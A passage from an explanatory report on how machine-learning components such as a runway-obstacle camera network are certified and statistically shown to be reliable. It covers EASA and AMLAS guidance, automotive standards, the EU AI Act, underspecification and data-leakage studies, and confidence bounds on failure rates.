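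EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the error rate in use can exceed the error rate in training. One classical version, for N training images drawn independently from the conditions of use, is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of networks is. For a two-way classifier, d is the size of the largest set of images that the family can label in every possible way, using different weights for different labellings if needed.

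Suppose d is 10,000, which is small for an image classifier, the team has a million training images, and it accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails. The formula gives 0.23, so even if the network made no mistakes on the training images, the team could conclude only that its error rate in use is below 23%, while the requirement is 0.1%.

EASA concedes the problem and suggests that applicants use a large, separate test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the network's complexity. For now, a learning-process objective therefore becomes a demand for test evidence.

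### Verifying the trained network

The team now runs the network on the test set, records its performance and passes the result to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. It also tests each requirement it can check at this stage. EASA adds several checks that have no close equivalent in conventional software.

To check the learning algorithm, the team retrains the network after replacing some images, corrupting some labels or choosing different starting weights, and records how much the result varies. If a few changed labels produce a very different network, the test results for the chosen one may depend heavily on luck. To check the chosen network itself, the team tests it on images with realistic camera noise, fog or snow, images from outside the ODD, and images deliberately altered to mislead it. EASA considers formal proof promising for this work but notes that, so far, it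 covers only small neighbourhoods of inputs.

The team also has to check its verification work, including whether it has evaluated performance for every pair of ODD parameters. The four parameters above form 134 pairs of values, far fewer than the 480 full combinations. But a network could handle rain at dusk, a deer at dusk and a deer in the rain, and still miss a deer in the rain at dusk.

This half of the W ends with a description of the trained network, which the developers then have to reproduce on the aircraft.

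### Moving the network onto the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on graphics processors. The aircraft's computer may store numbers less precisely or add them in a different order, which can change the total because computers round at each step. The network on the aircraft may therefore give slightly different outputs from the one the team tested.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French research agency ONERA, describes how to limit the differences between a trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft. The method starts from a description of the network that leaves out everything to do with training and defines each calculation unambiguously. The training team states the largest error it can accept, and the implementation team works out how much of that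 error can come from moving the network to the aircraft. If E is the largest error of the trained network on the test data and D is the largest difference between its outputs and those of the aircraft's version, the largest error on the aircraft cannot exceed E + D.

For a classifier like the runway network, the calculation depends on the scores near the decision threshold. Suppose the network gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and reports "clear" above 0.5. The original version gets 5 of 20,000 test images wrong, and no score changes by more than 0.01 on the aircraft's computer. Only images that originally scored between 0.49 and 0.51 can then be classified differently. If nine correctly classified images lie in that band, the aircraft's version makes at most 14 mistakes on the test set, or 0.07%. The team doesn't have to repeat every earlier check, but the guarantee covers only the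 images on which it compared the scores.

Valot and colleagues define four levels of precision for the description of the trained network. The first gives only the mathematics. The second also fixes the number format, the third adds the order of operations, and the fourth adds how the hardware carries them out, which lets the aircraft reproduce the trained network's outputs exactly. A stricter description takes more work to implement but uses up less of the error allowance.

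For this step, the team records the implementation requirements, every conversion with an assessment of its effect, and the test results from the target computer. Throughout the project, the team keeps the data sets, tools and models under version control, and a quality assurance function checks that everyone followed the plan or justified departing from it.

### Networks that somebody else trained

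This account assumes that the team trained its network from scratch. Many image classifiers start from a network that another organisation trained on ordinary photographs, and the records of that training may be poor or missing. EASA lets an applicant who buys a finished model rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training evidence. If the documentation isn't good enough, the applicant has to meet the objectives itself, which could be impossible without the original data. Either way, the applicant must build its own test set and assess whether the model's original task and conditions match the new ones.

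### Where the aviation rules stand

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA does not promise that following it will lead to approval. EASA is also developing binding rules. On 10 November 2025, it published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

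In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), AI based on explicit logic, and systems that operate with a human present only remotely or not at all.

The industry standard is a single document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE described in August 2025 limited the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers could not use it for functions above Level C. For ground-based air traffic systems, whose levels have different names, the draft allowed use at one level higher than EASA's concept paper did. The draft did not cover information security or human factors.

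The committee's approach is partly performance-based, with thresholds for acceptable error, so a team could not satisfy the standard with records alone. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting reports, including one on use cases, was June 2027.

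### AMLAS

EASA's process is a list of objectives. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method called AMLAS in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS covers much of the same work as EASA's process but requires developers to argue for it as they go. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. At each stage, the team produces records and fills in an argument template to explain why those records support a safety claim. These arguments later become part of the safety case.

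For the runway camera, scoping would start from a hazard, such as an aircraft landing on an occupied runway, and establish what the network must do to help avoid it. The next stage turns that role into testable requirements, such as detecting objects above a certain size from a certain distance. The team has to justify this step in writing, for instance by explaining why it is acceptable to ignore a 20-centimetre bolt.

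AMLAS also requires relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, and a justification of the choices made. It keeps the verification set hidden from developers, who use separate images for their own tests. This is stricter than only forbidding the two sets from sharing images. At deployment, the team logs erroneous behaviour.

An auditor with EASA's list can confirm that a data set exists and that somebody reviewed it. The AMLAS argument also gives reasons that the auditor can dispute, such as why 50 images of wet runways should be enough. Those reasons can still be bad, and because AMLAS is a method rather than a regulation, using it does not by itself entitle anyone to approval.

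### Road vehicles

The car industry has also moved from a standard for hand-written software to one for AI. ISO 26262, its adaptation of IEC 61508, grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that the grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. A pedestrian detector that brakes the car would rate as high-risk on all three if the driver had stopped watching the road.

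ISO 26262 requires methods suited to readable code, such as inspecting it and measuring its structural coverage. Borg and colleagues held workshops with car industry experts in Sweden, who confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with the way deep networks work.

Another difficulty is that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, whereas a network that overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat may be running exactly as its developers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough.

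ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024 and extends both standards to AI. It covers inadequate outputs as well as errors in development and random hardware faults. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manage the data sets through their own life cycle, verify and validate the component, argue that it is safe and monitor it after release. The safety analysis also covers the data. For the pedestrian detector, the team would ask what could go wrong if the training set contained few people in dark coats, and record what it did in response. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before there is enough agreement or experience for a full standard.

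### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI by use, across all industries. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its use is on a list that includes screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Providers of these systems have duties similar to those of avionics developers.

| Duty for high-risk systems | What a provider has to do |
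|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors and as complete as possible |
| Technical documentation | Show how the system meets the requirements |
| Record-keeping | Design the system to log events automatically |
| Information for users | Explain its purpose, accuracy and limits |
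| Human oversight | Let people monitor the system, override it and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Achieve an appropriate level of each and keep to it |

Providers also need a quality management system and an assessment that the product conforms to the requirements. The Act sets no failure rate, so an "appropriate" level of accuracy depends on technical standards and the system's purpose.

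Most of these duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, moved their start dates from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These duties will apply to the runway network indirectly. The Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles under their own safety laws, but amends those laws so that future rules on AI safety components take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. The airline's supplier would therefore answer to an aviation authority under aviation rules, while a company selling software to rank job applicants would have to comply with the Act itself.

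## Does an adequate process make a network reliable?

Suppose the runway team has met every objective that EASA sets at Level C and has the records to show it. The authority still wants to know how often the network will be wrong. To get from the records to an answer, it would have to reason roughly as follows:

- The process removes certain kinds of fault, such as wrong labels or a corrupted weights file.
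- Faults of those kinds cause most failures.
- A system built by the process will therefore seldom fail.

Besides these two premises, the conclusion requires that the process remove nearly all of the faults in question and that any remaining faults rarely cause failures in use. A team could remove 99 faults out of 100, and the remaining one could still make the network fail on every wet runway.

### The service record of certified avionics

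For hand-written software, the best support for this reasoning is the safety record of airliners. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reviewed the 22 years since DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was published. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had blamed a software failure for the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers. Daniels, who worked in the industry, found this comforting but surprising.

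Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The software did what its requirements specified. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, repeat the claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because certified software failed, which holds only if "failure" means that software departs from its requirements. Daniels had already noticed, in a catalogue of computer-related incidents, that in most of them the software met requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. One of these incidents was an Airbus A320 overrunning the runway at Warsaw.

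The record therefore suggests that the process is good at making software match its written requirements. This helps little with the runway network, which has very few written requirements.

The process may not be solely responsible for the safety record either. Daniels quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thought the industry's experience, caution and safety culture might also have contributed. Pilots also prevent losses. When a failed data unit upset the flight of a Boeing 777 near Perth, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally, so the incident doesn't appear in the record of lost aircraft. No comparable fleet flies with software developed another way, so we can't tell how much worse the record would have been without the standard.

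### Do higher assurance levels mean fewer failures?

If a more rigorous process makes software more reliable, software at Level A should fail less often than software at Level C. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked how much evidence there was that risk varies with the level, and questioned the assumptions behind the standards. He discussed an alternative in which developers would use evidence about the product itself to show that software is safe, rather than following a prescribed process.

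Thirteen years later, Daniels could find no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, on differences between the levels or on the value of any single objective. He did cite a study by Andy German, who had used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on the avionics software of the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. German found no significant difference in anomalies between Levels A and B. This is weak evidence against the levels, since A has only two more objectives than B and many anomalies would never cause a failure. He did find a difference between programming languages. Code in C had consistently high anomaly rates, while code in SPARK, the best language, had one anomaly per 250 lines. Some development choices therefore seem to affect the number of faults, though nobody has shown that the choice of level does.

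The standard makes no such claim, since it assigns no failure rate to any level. The requirement that flight controls fail at most once in a billion hours is a target for the aircraft's function. Meeting the software objectives doesn't measure whether the software achieves that target, although Levy and Perl cite the requirement as proof that aviation has verifiable numerical thresholds. Daniels and Tudor report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that EASA will not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against an error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

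Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of how the levels could still matter. Assurance work consists largely of examining documents and code, and at this stage nobody expects to find faults. Finding some would cast doubt on the development process. What the extra work provides, on their account, is more confidence that the software contains no faults at all. Let q be the probability that it has none, and p its probability of failure on demand if it has some. Then:

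chance of n demands without failure = q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)ⁿ

If q is 0.99, this chance never falls below 99%, however many flights the fleet makes. A process that justified a high q would therefore support a very strong claim about reliability. The paper proposes ways to estimate q but reports no results. One way is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw in their detailed requirements.

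The explanation works for written software because such software might be perfect. The runway network isn't expected to be right about every image, and its requirement allows one wrong report in 1,000. Its q is therefore practically zero, so the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the result for a given n depends only on how small p is. Rigorous development can support a belief that a short program has no faults left, but we know that an image classifier still makes some errors, so its development process would have to show that they are rare.

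A system containing a network can be free of errors if someone has specified every answer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used networks to compress large tables of collision-avoidance advice to fit in an aircraft's memory, and designed their method to suit EASA's W-shaped process. Their best designs gave the right advice for at least 97% of the table's entries. The researchers ran every entry through the network and stored the ones it got wrong in a second, smaller table, which the system consults first. The combined system is correct at every point in the original table, though not necessarily between points. Because this guarantee comes from checking every answer, it doesn't depend on how well the network was trained. The researchers note that even a poor network can be made safe this way if the second table is large enough. The runway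 team can't do the same because it has no table of all possible images.

### One process, many networks

If a good process produced reliable networks, repeating it exactly should produce equally reliable ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this at Google in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, which is data from the same source as the training data but not used in training.

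The researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet images, on strongly distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table shows the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation in percentage points.

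| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the results follow a bell curve, about 95% of such networks would score between 15% and 25% on pixelated images, so one could be right far more often than another with the same development history. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to accuracy on distorted ones, and a network that did well on one distortion did not reliably do well on another. BiT was more accurate throughout, but the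 accuracy of its copies also varied much more on some distortions than on ordinary images.

The same thing happened with networks intended for medical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's sample had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference in variation less than 1% of the time. An airline that replaced its runway cameras with a new model could have the same problem.

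In a third case, they trained 100 language networks to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers also measured how far each network relied on gender when linking pronouns to occupations, and compared this with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some networks relied on the stereotype much more than others.

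The development records of the 50 ResNet-50 networks would be identical except for the seed, so an auditor could not tell from them which network performs best on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the result of a stress test, such as one using pixelated images, applies to the particular trained network tested and not to the design or method used to produce it.

EASA's requirement to retrain the network and record how the result varies would reveal this problem only if the team ran its noise, fog and snow tests on every retrained network. A team that compared the 50 networks on ordinary images alone would report an extremely stable process. Even with the extra tests, the team would learn only about the conditions it had thought to include.

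The development process can still be useful if a network will only be used on images like those in training, because the pipeline delivered the same average accuracy on such images every time. Even on those images, the networks made different errors, and any two of the ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of them on average. The experiments also used the strongest distortions in the collection they came from, and they measured accuracy on test images, not failures in service.

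### How a bad process can flatter a network

A mistake in the development process can make the failure count wrong, so the authority can't safely ignore the process and rely on the count alone. One example is data leakage, where the way data is collected, sampled or prepared creates a misleading link between a model's inputs and the correct answers. The link is absent in real use, so the model usually looks better in tests than it is.

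Suppose 12,000 of the runway team's 20,000 test images are near copies of training images, and the network is wrong on one in 10,000 of the near copies and one in 500 of the new images. The team would expect about one error among the near copies and 16 among the new images, or 17 in total. That is an error rate of 0.085%, so the network appears to meet its limit of 0.1%. On new approaches it would be wrong 0.2% of the time, which is twice the limit.

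Leakage can occur even when no image appears in both sets. If the team staged all its pictures of trucks on runways at one disused airfield, the network could learn to recognise the airfield instead of the trucks and still do very well on test pictures taken there.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of errors in scientific papers that used machine learning. The reviews found leakage in all 17 fields they covered, including medicine, genomics and computer security, and in 294 papers in total. This count is a minimum, partly because most of the reviewers did not check the papers' code or data. It also doesn't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors instead of sampling all papers.

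Some of the errors were elementary, such as testing a model on its own training data. Others took knowledge of the subject to recognize. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test no longer represented the people being studied. The runway team would make the same mistake if it discarded every image that its labellers found difficult.

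Kapoor and Narayanan repeated work on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. Several papers had claimed that complex machine learning models did this much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. They found 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all of their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading journals.

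One team had filled gaps in its data using the training and test sets together, so information from the test set had reached the model. Two others had misused a data set whose gaps had already been filled, and the fourth had included inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex model's lead in score fell from 0.14 to 0.01, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

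Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of the study, that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. They propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, explaining, for example, why no information could have passed from the test set into training. They tried the sheet on the four faulty papers and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in each.

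This is encouraging for process checks, but Kapoor and Narayanan already knew what the errors were when they tried the sheet. They acknowledge that a team could fill in the sheet wrongly and give reviewers false confidence, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. An auditor of the runway network would therefore need the images and the scripts that divided them, as well as the team's account of its work.

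The four papers had passed peer review at journals, which is much less thorough than a certification audit, so their error rate is weak evidence of how often leakage occurs in avionics projects. But the problem also occurs outside academic work, since Kapoor and Narayanan also cite inflated performance estimates for systems that predict child maltreatment. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem.

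### What the records are good for

To test directly whether an adequate process makes a network reliable, researchers would compare how well different teams met the process objectives with how often their networks later failed. D'Amour and colleagues kept the process fixed, and Kapoor and Narayanan studied measured performance rather than failures in use, so neither study made this comparison. Daniels doubted that the industry would release such data for hand-written software, or even that the data existed. He suggested that teams could instead verify the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects each found. Researchers could run a similar experiment with networks by giving several teams the same task, holding them to different objectives and testing their networks on images that none of the teams had seen. Aviation has no service record yet for networks developed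 to ED-324, because the standard is still a draft.

Without such a comparison, good records do not justify a failure rate. They do support narrower conclusions that the authority needs before it can interpret any test. Records of where the images came from, who labelled them and how the team divided them establish that the test data are what the team says they are. Without those records, a network that makes 17 errors in 20,000 images could meet its requirement or have twice the permitted failure rate.

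The records also show which known faults the team looked for, how it searched for them and what it found. An auditor can check that someone searched for near copies across the data sets, had the labels reviewed and repeated the training with different seeds. This work by the team lowers the chance that those faults are present. It gives much less reason for confidence about faults that nobody thought of, such as the network having learned to recognise an airfield.

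Version control and comparing outputs on the aircraft's computer show that the network in service is the one the team tested. Rebuilding hand-written software from the same source code should produce a program that behaves the same way. However, if the runway team lost its network's weights and retrained with the same data and settings but a new random seed, it would get a different network, and the old test results would not apply to it.

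## How do test results become a reliability figure, and how small a failure rate can they support?

Suppose the runway team's records are in order, its test images come from the same mix of approaches that the network will meet in service, and the team runs the test and counts the wrong reports. The requirement allows one wrong report in 1,000, so the network could make an error in the test and still meet it. It could also give a run of correct reports and then get the next one wrong. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a trained network will always make some errors that nobody can repair one by one, so its test results can only be interpreted statistically. The calculations for doing this are much older than neural networks.

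### A test without failures

With a pfd of p, the chance of n correct reports in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if the approaches are independent draws from the operational profile. Even a network that only just meets the target would usually get through 100 approaches, so passing such a short test means little. The team needs a test long enough that a network which misses its target would probably fail. If the team accepts a 5% chance of being fooled and the target is p₀, the test must satisfy:

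(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀)

For a target of 0.001, n is 2,995. If the network makes no mistakes on that many approaches, the team can say with 95% confidence that the network's pfd is below 0.001. When p₀ is small, n is approximately 3/p₀, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p₀) is about −p₀.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. The same target needs 693 approaches at 50% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components.

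The formula counts independent demands, which may be far fewer than the images. If the team took ten pictures on each of 300 approaches, and the network always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 images would count as 300 demands. A perfect score would then support a failure rate limit of only about 1%, ten times the target.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good networks. A network with a pfd of 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a failure. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, a network would fail the test about one time in four.

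### When the network makes mistakes

The team can avoid rejecting so many good networks by running a longer test that allows some failures. Clopper and Pearson published a method for this in 1934. Suppose k of n demands fail. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n demands fail. If k is zero, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the equation becomes the one for a test without failures. A Clopper-Pearson interval also has a lower limit, the value of p at which k or more failures would be equally unlikely. A two-sided 95% interval sets the probability at each limit to 2.5%.

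| Failures | Approaches needed to show a pfd below 0.001 with 95% confidence | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 0.021% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 0.032% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 0.048% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 0.059% |

With 20,000 test approaches, the team can allow up to 12 failures. A network with a pfd of 0.0005 has a 79% chance of passing this longer test. Seventeen failures would be too many. The observed rate would be 0.085%, which is below the target, but the upper limit would be about 0.13%, which is above it. A network that slightly misses the target could easily have produced the same result.

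Many textbooks give a simpler formula, which treats the number of failures as if it followed a bell curve:

upper limit = k/n + 1.645 × √[(k/n) × (1 − k/n) / n]

The formula works well when there are plenty of failures and plenty of successes, but not when there are few or no failures. If k is zero, the whole expression is zero, so after ten correct reports the team would conclude that the network never fails. Suppose a network has a pfd of exactly 0.001 and the team tests it on 1,000 approaches. There is a 37% chance that it makes no mistakes, in which case the formula gives a limit of zero. The limit is therefore too low 37% of the time, although it should be too low at most 5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson limit errs no more often than stated, whatever the true pfd and the size of the test. In most cases it errs less often, so it is slightly cautious.

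### Confidence is not the probability that the network is safe

In the claim "95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001", the 95% describes the method used to calculate the limit. If many teams used that method on many networks, at most 5% of the limits they calculated would be too low. This doesn't mean that a particular network has a 95% chance of meeting its target. Kalra and Paddock explain that once the data have been collected, a particular limit either lies above the true rate or doesn't, which is why statisticians speak of confidence rather than probability.

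The share of passing networks that miss the target depends heavily on the mix of networks submitted. Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 networks, of which 900 have a pfd of 0.0012, slightly too high, and 100 have a pfd of 0.0002. Each must complete 2,995 approaches without a failure. About 25 of the 900 inadequate networks and 55 of the 100 good ones will pass, so nearly a third of the networks that pass miss the target. If 900 had been good and 100 inadequate, the share would have been about half of one percent, with the same test and confidence level.

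To get a probability for one network, an assessor has to say how plausible each pfd was before the test. Statisticians call this starting belief a prior, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the test results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n demands without failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and adding up the values below the target gives:

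probability that pfd ≤ p₀ = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

With a uniform prior and a target of 0.001, the Bayesian calculation reaches 95% after 2,994 approaches without a failure, one fewer than the Clopper-Pearson limit requires. The difference is also one approach when there are failures, because the Bayesian limit with a uniform prior always equals the Clopper-Pearson limit for a test with one more success.

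The two numbers are almost the same, but the Bayesian result is what the authority asked for. It can also be used to predict future performance. After 2,994 correct reports, the chance of a wrong report on the next approach is 1 in 2,996, and the chance of no wrong reports in the next 2,995 approaches is exactly 50%. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian interpretation. They find the classical one contrived because it depends on a set of experiments that nobody has performed.

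The drawback is that the result depends on the prior, and a uniform prior is pessimistic. It implies that, before the test, the network had an even chance of being wrong more than half the time and a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting its target. That is implausible for a network that had done well throughout development. An assessor could use a more favourable prior based on the development process, but would have to justify it.

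### CORE-RL

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson limit to policies, which are controllers that have learned by trial and error which action to choose for each observation. The researchers, from IIT Madras and Ericsson, consider a customer who buys a policy, for example to run part of a mobile phone network, and may query it but not inspect its internals. The customer can still run the policy many times and count failures.

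Each demand is a complete episode in a simulator. An episode fails if the policy does not achieve its task or if it exceeds a set limit on unsafe behaviour. Both conditions are needed because a policy that ended every episode immediately would avoid unsafe behaviour without achieving its task. The researchers reset the simulator to a new random state before each episode to keep the episodes independent.

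They trained policies with four methods on three tasks, which used an ant-like walking robot, a small car and a simple point-shaped robot. They ran each of the 12 policies for 10,000 episodes in every setting. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure probability, at 90% confidence, was at most 5%. Only two of the 12 passed in the basic setting, which had no added noise. The table shows four of the results. TRPO is a common training method, and its "Lagrangian" version adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

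| Policy | Failed the task | Went over the safety budget | Either | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |

A customer who checked only whether the ant completed its task would have accepted the first policy, which was unsafe in almost every episode. The car policy failed because the upper limit on its failure rate was slightly above 5%, although the observed rate was below 5%.

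The limit for the car was that high partly because the researchers tested each policy in nine noise settings. To keep the chance of at least one error among the nine to no more than 10%, they allowed each setting a ninth of that, which raises every limit. In a single test at 90% confidence, the limit for the car would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

GS and colleagues also wanted a guaranteed minimum for the average reward, the score a policy earns in an episode. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of possible scores. The resulting minimum was of little use because the range they assumed was 20,000 points wide. The point robot's best policy averaged 21.7, but its guaranteed minimum was −278. Counting failures gives much tighter limits, since each episode contributes only a zero or a one.

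The paper calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence would have taken at least 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten or 2,275 with 100. The closer a policy's failure rate is to the limit, the longer the test has to be. GS and colleagues suggest that customers could save effort by starting small and adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. However, the Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes that the customer fixed the number of episodes in advance. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure. If the customer responds to a single failure by extending the test to 77 episodes, the policy's chance of passing rises to 14.5%, and further extensions would raise it again. A customer who wants to test in stages therefore needs stricter limits at each stage.

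The results hold only for these policies, trained from a single random seed, and for the simulated conditions. When the researchers added sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range, the failure rate of the point robot's best policy rose from 2.9% to 38.9% of episodes. They have not yet tried the method on a system in real use.

### One failure in a billion hours

The runway camera needs 2,995 approaches, which a fleet of 100 aircraft, each making six approaches a day, would complete in five days. The table shows how long the same fleet would take to meet stricter targets, assuming it records no failures.

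| Target pfd | Failure-free approaches needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 16 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 14 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 13,700 years |

For systems that work continuously, such as flight controls, engineers count failures per hour. If a system fails λ times per hour on average, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. Flight controls are required to fail at most once in a billion hours, so testing a single system to that standard would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

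Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood began asking about this in the 1980s, when Airbus claimed in its sales talk that its computerised flight controls had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. Littlewood wanted to know how a required failure rate had come to be presented as an achieved one.

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could show a system to be ultrareliable, meaning that it fails less than once in ten million hours. They gave the stricter example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the expected wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought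 the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli went on to examine two ways around the problem. One was the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement seen as programmers repeatedly run the software until it fails and correct the fault. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input had fallen from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a trend to this program and five others, and calculated how many corrections each would need for flight-control work at ten inputs per second. Finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Even if the trend continued indefinitely, the remaining faults would rarely cause failures, and the programmers would have to wait for each one to appear.

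The other was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. Testing can establish a failure rate of one input in a million for each version. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Without that assumption, at one input per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

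Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible test could show that the versions of a much more reliable system fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

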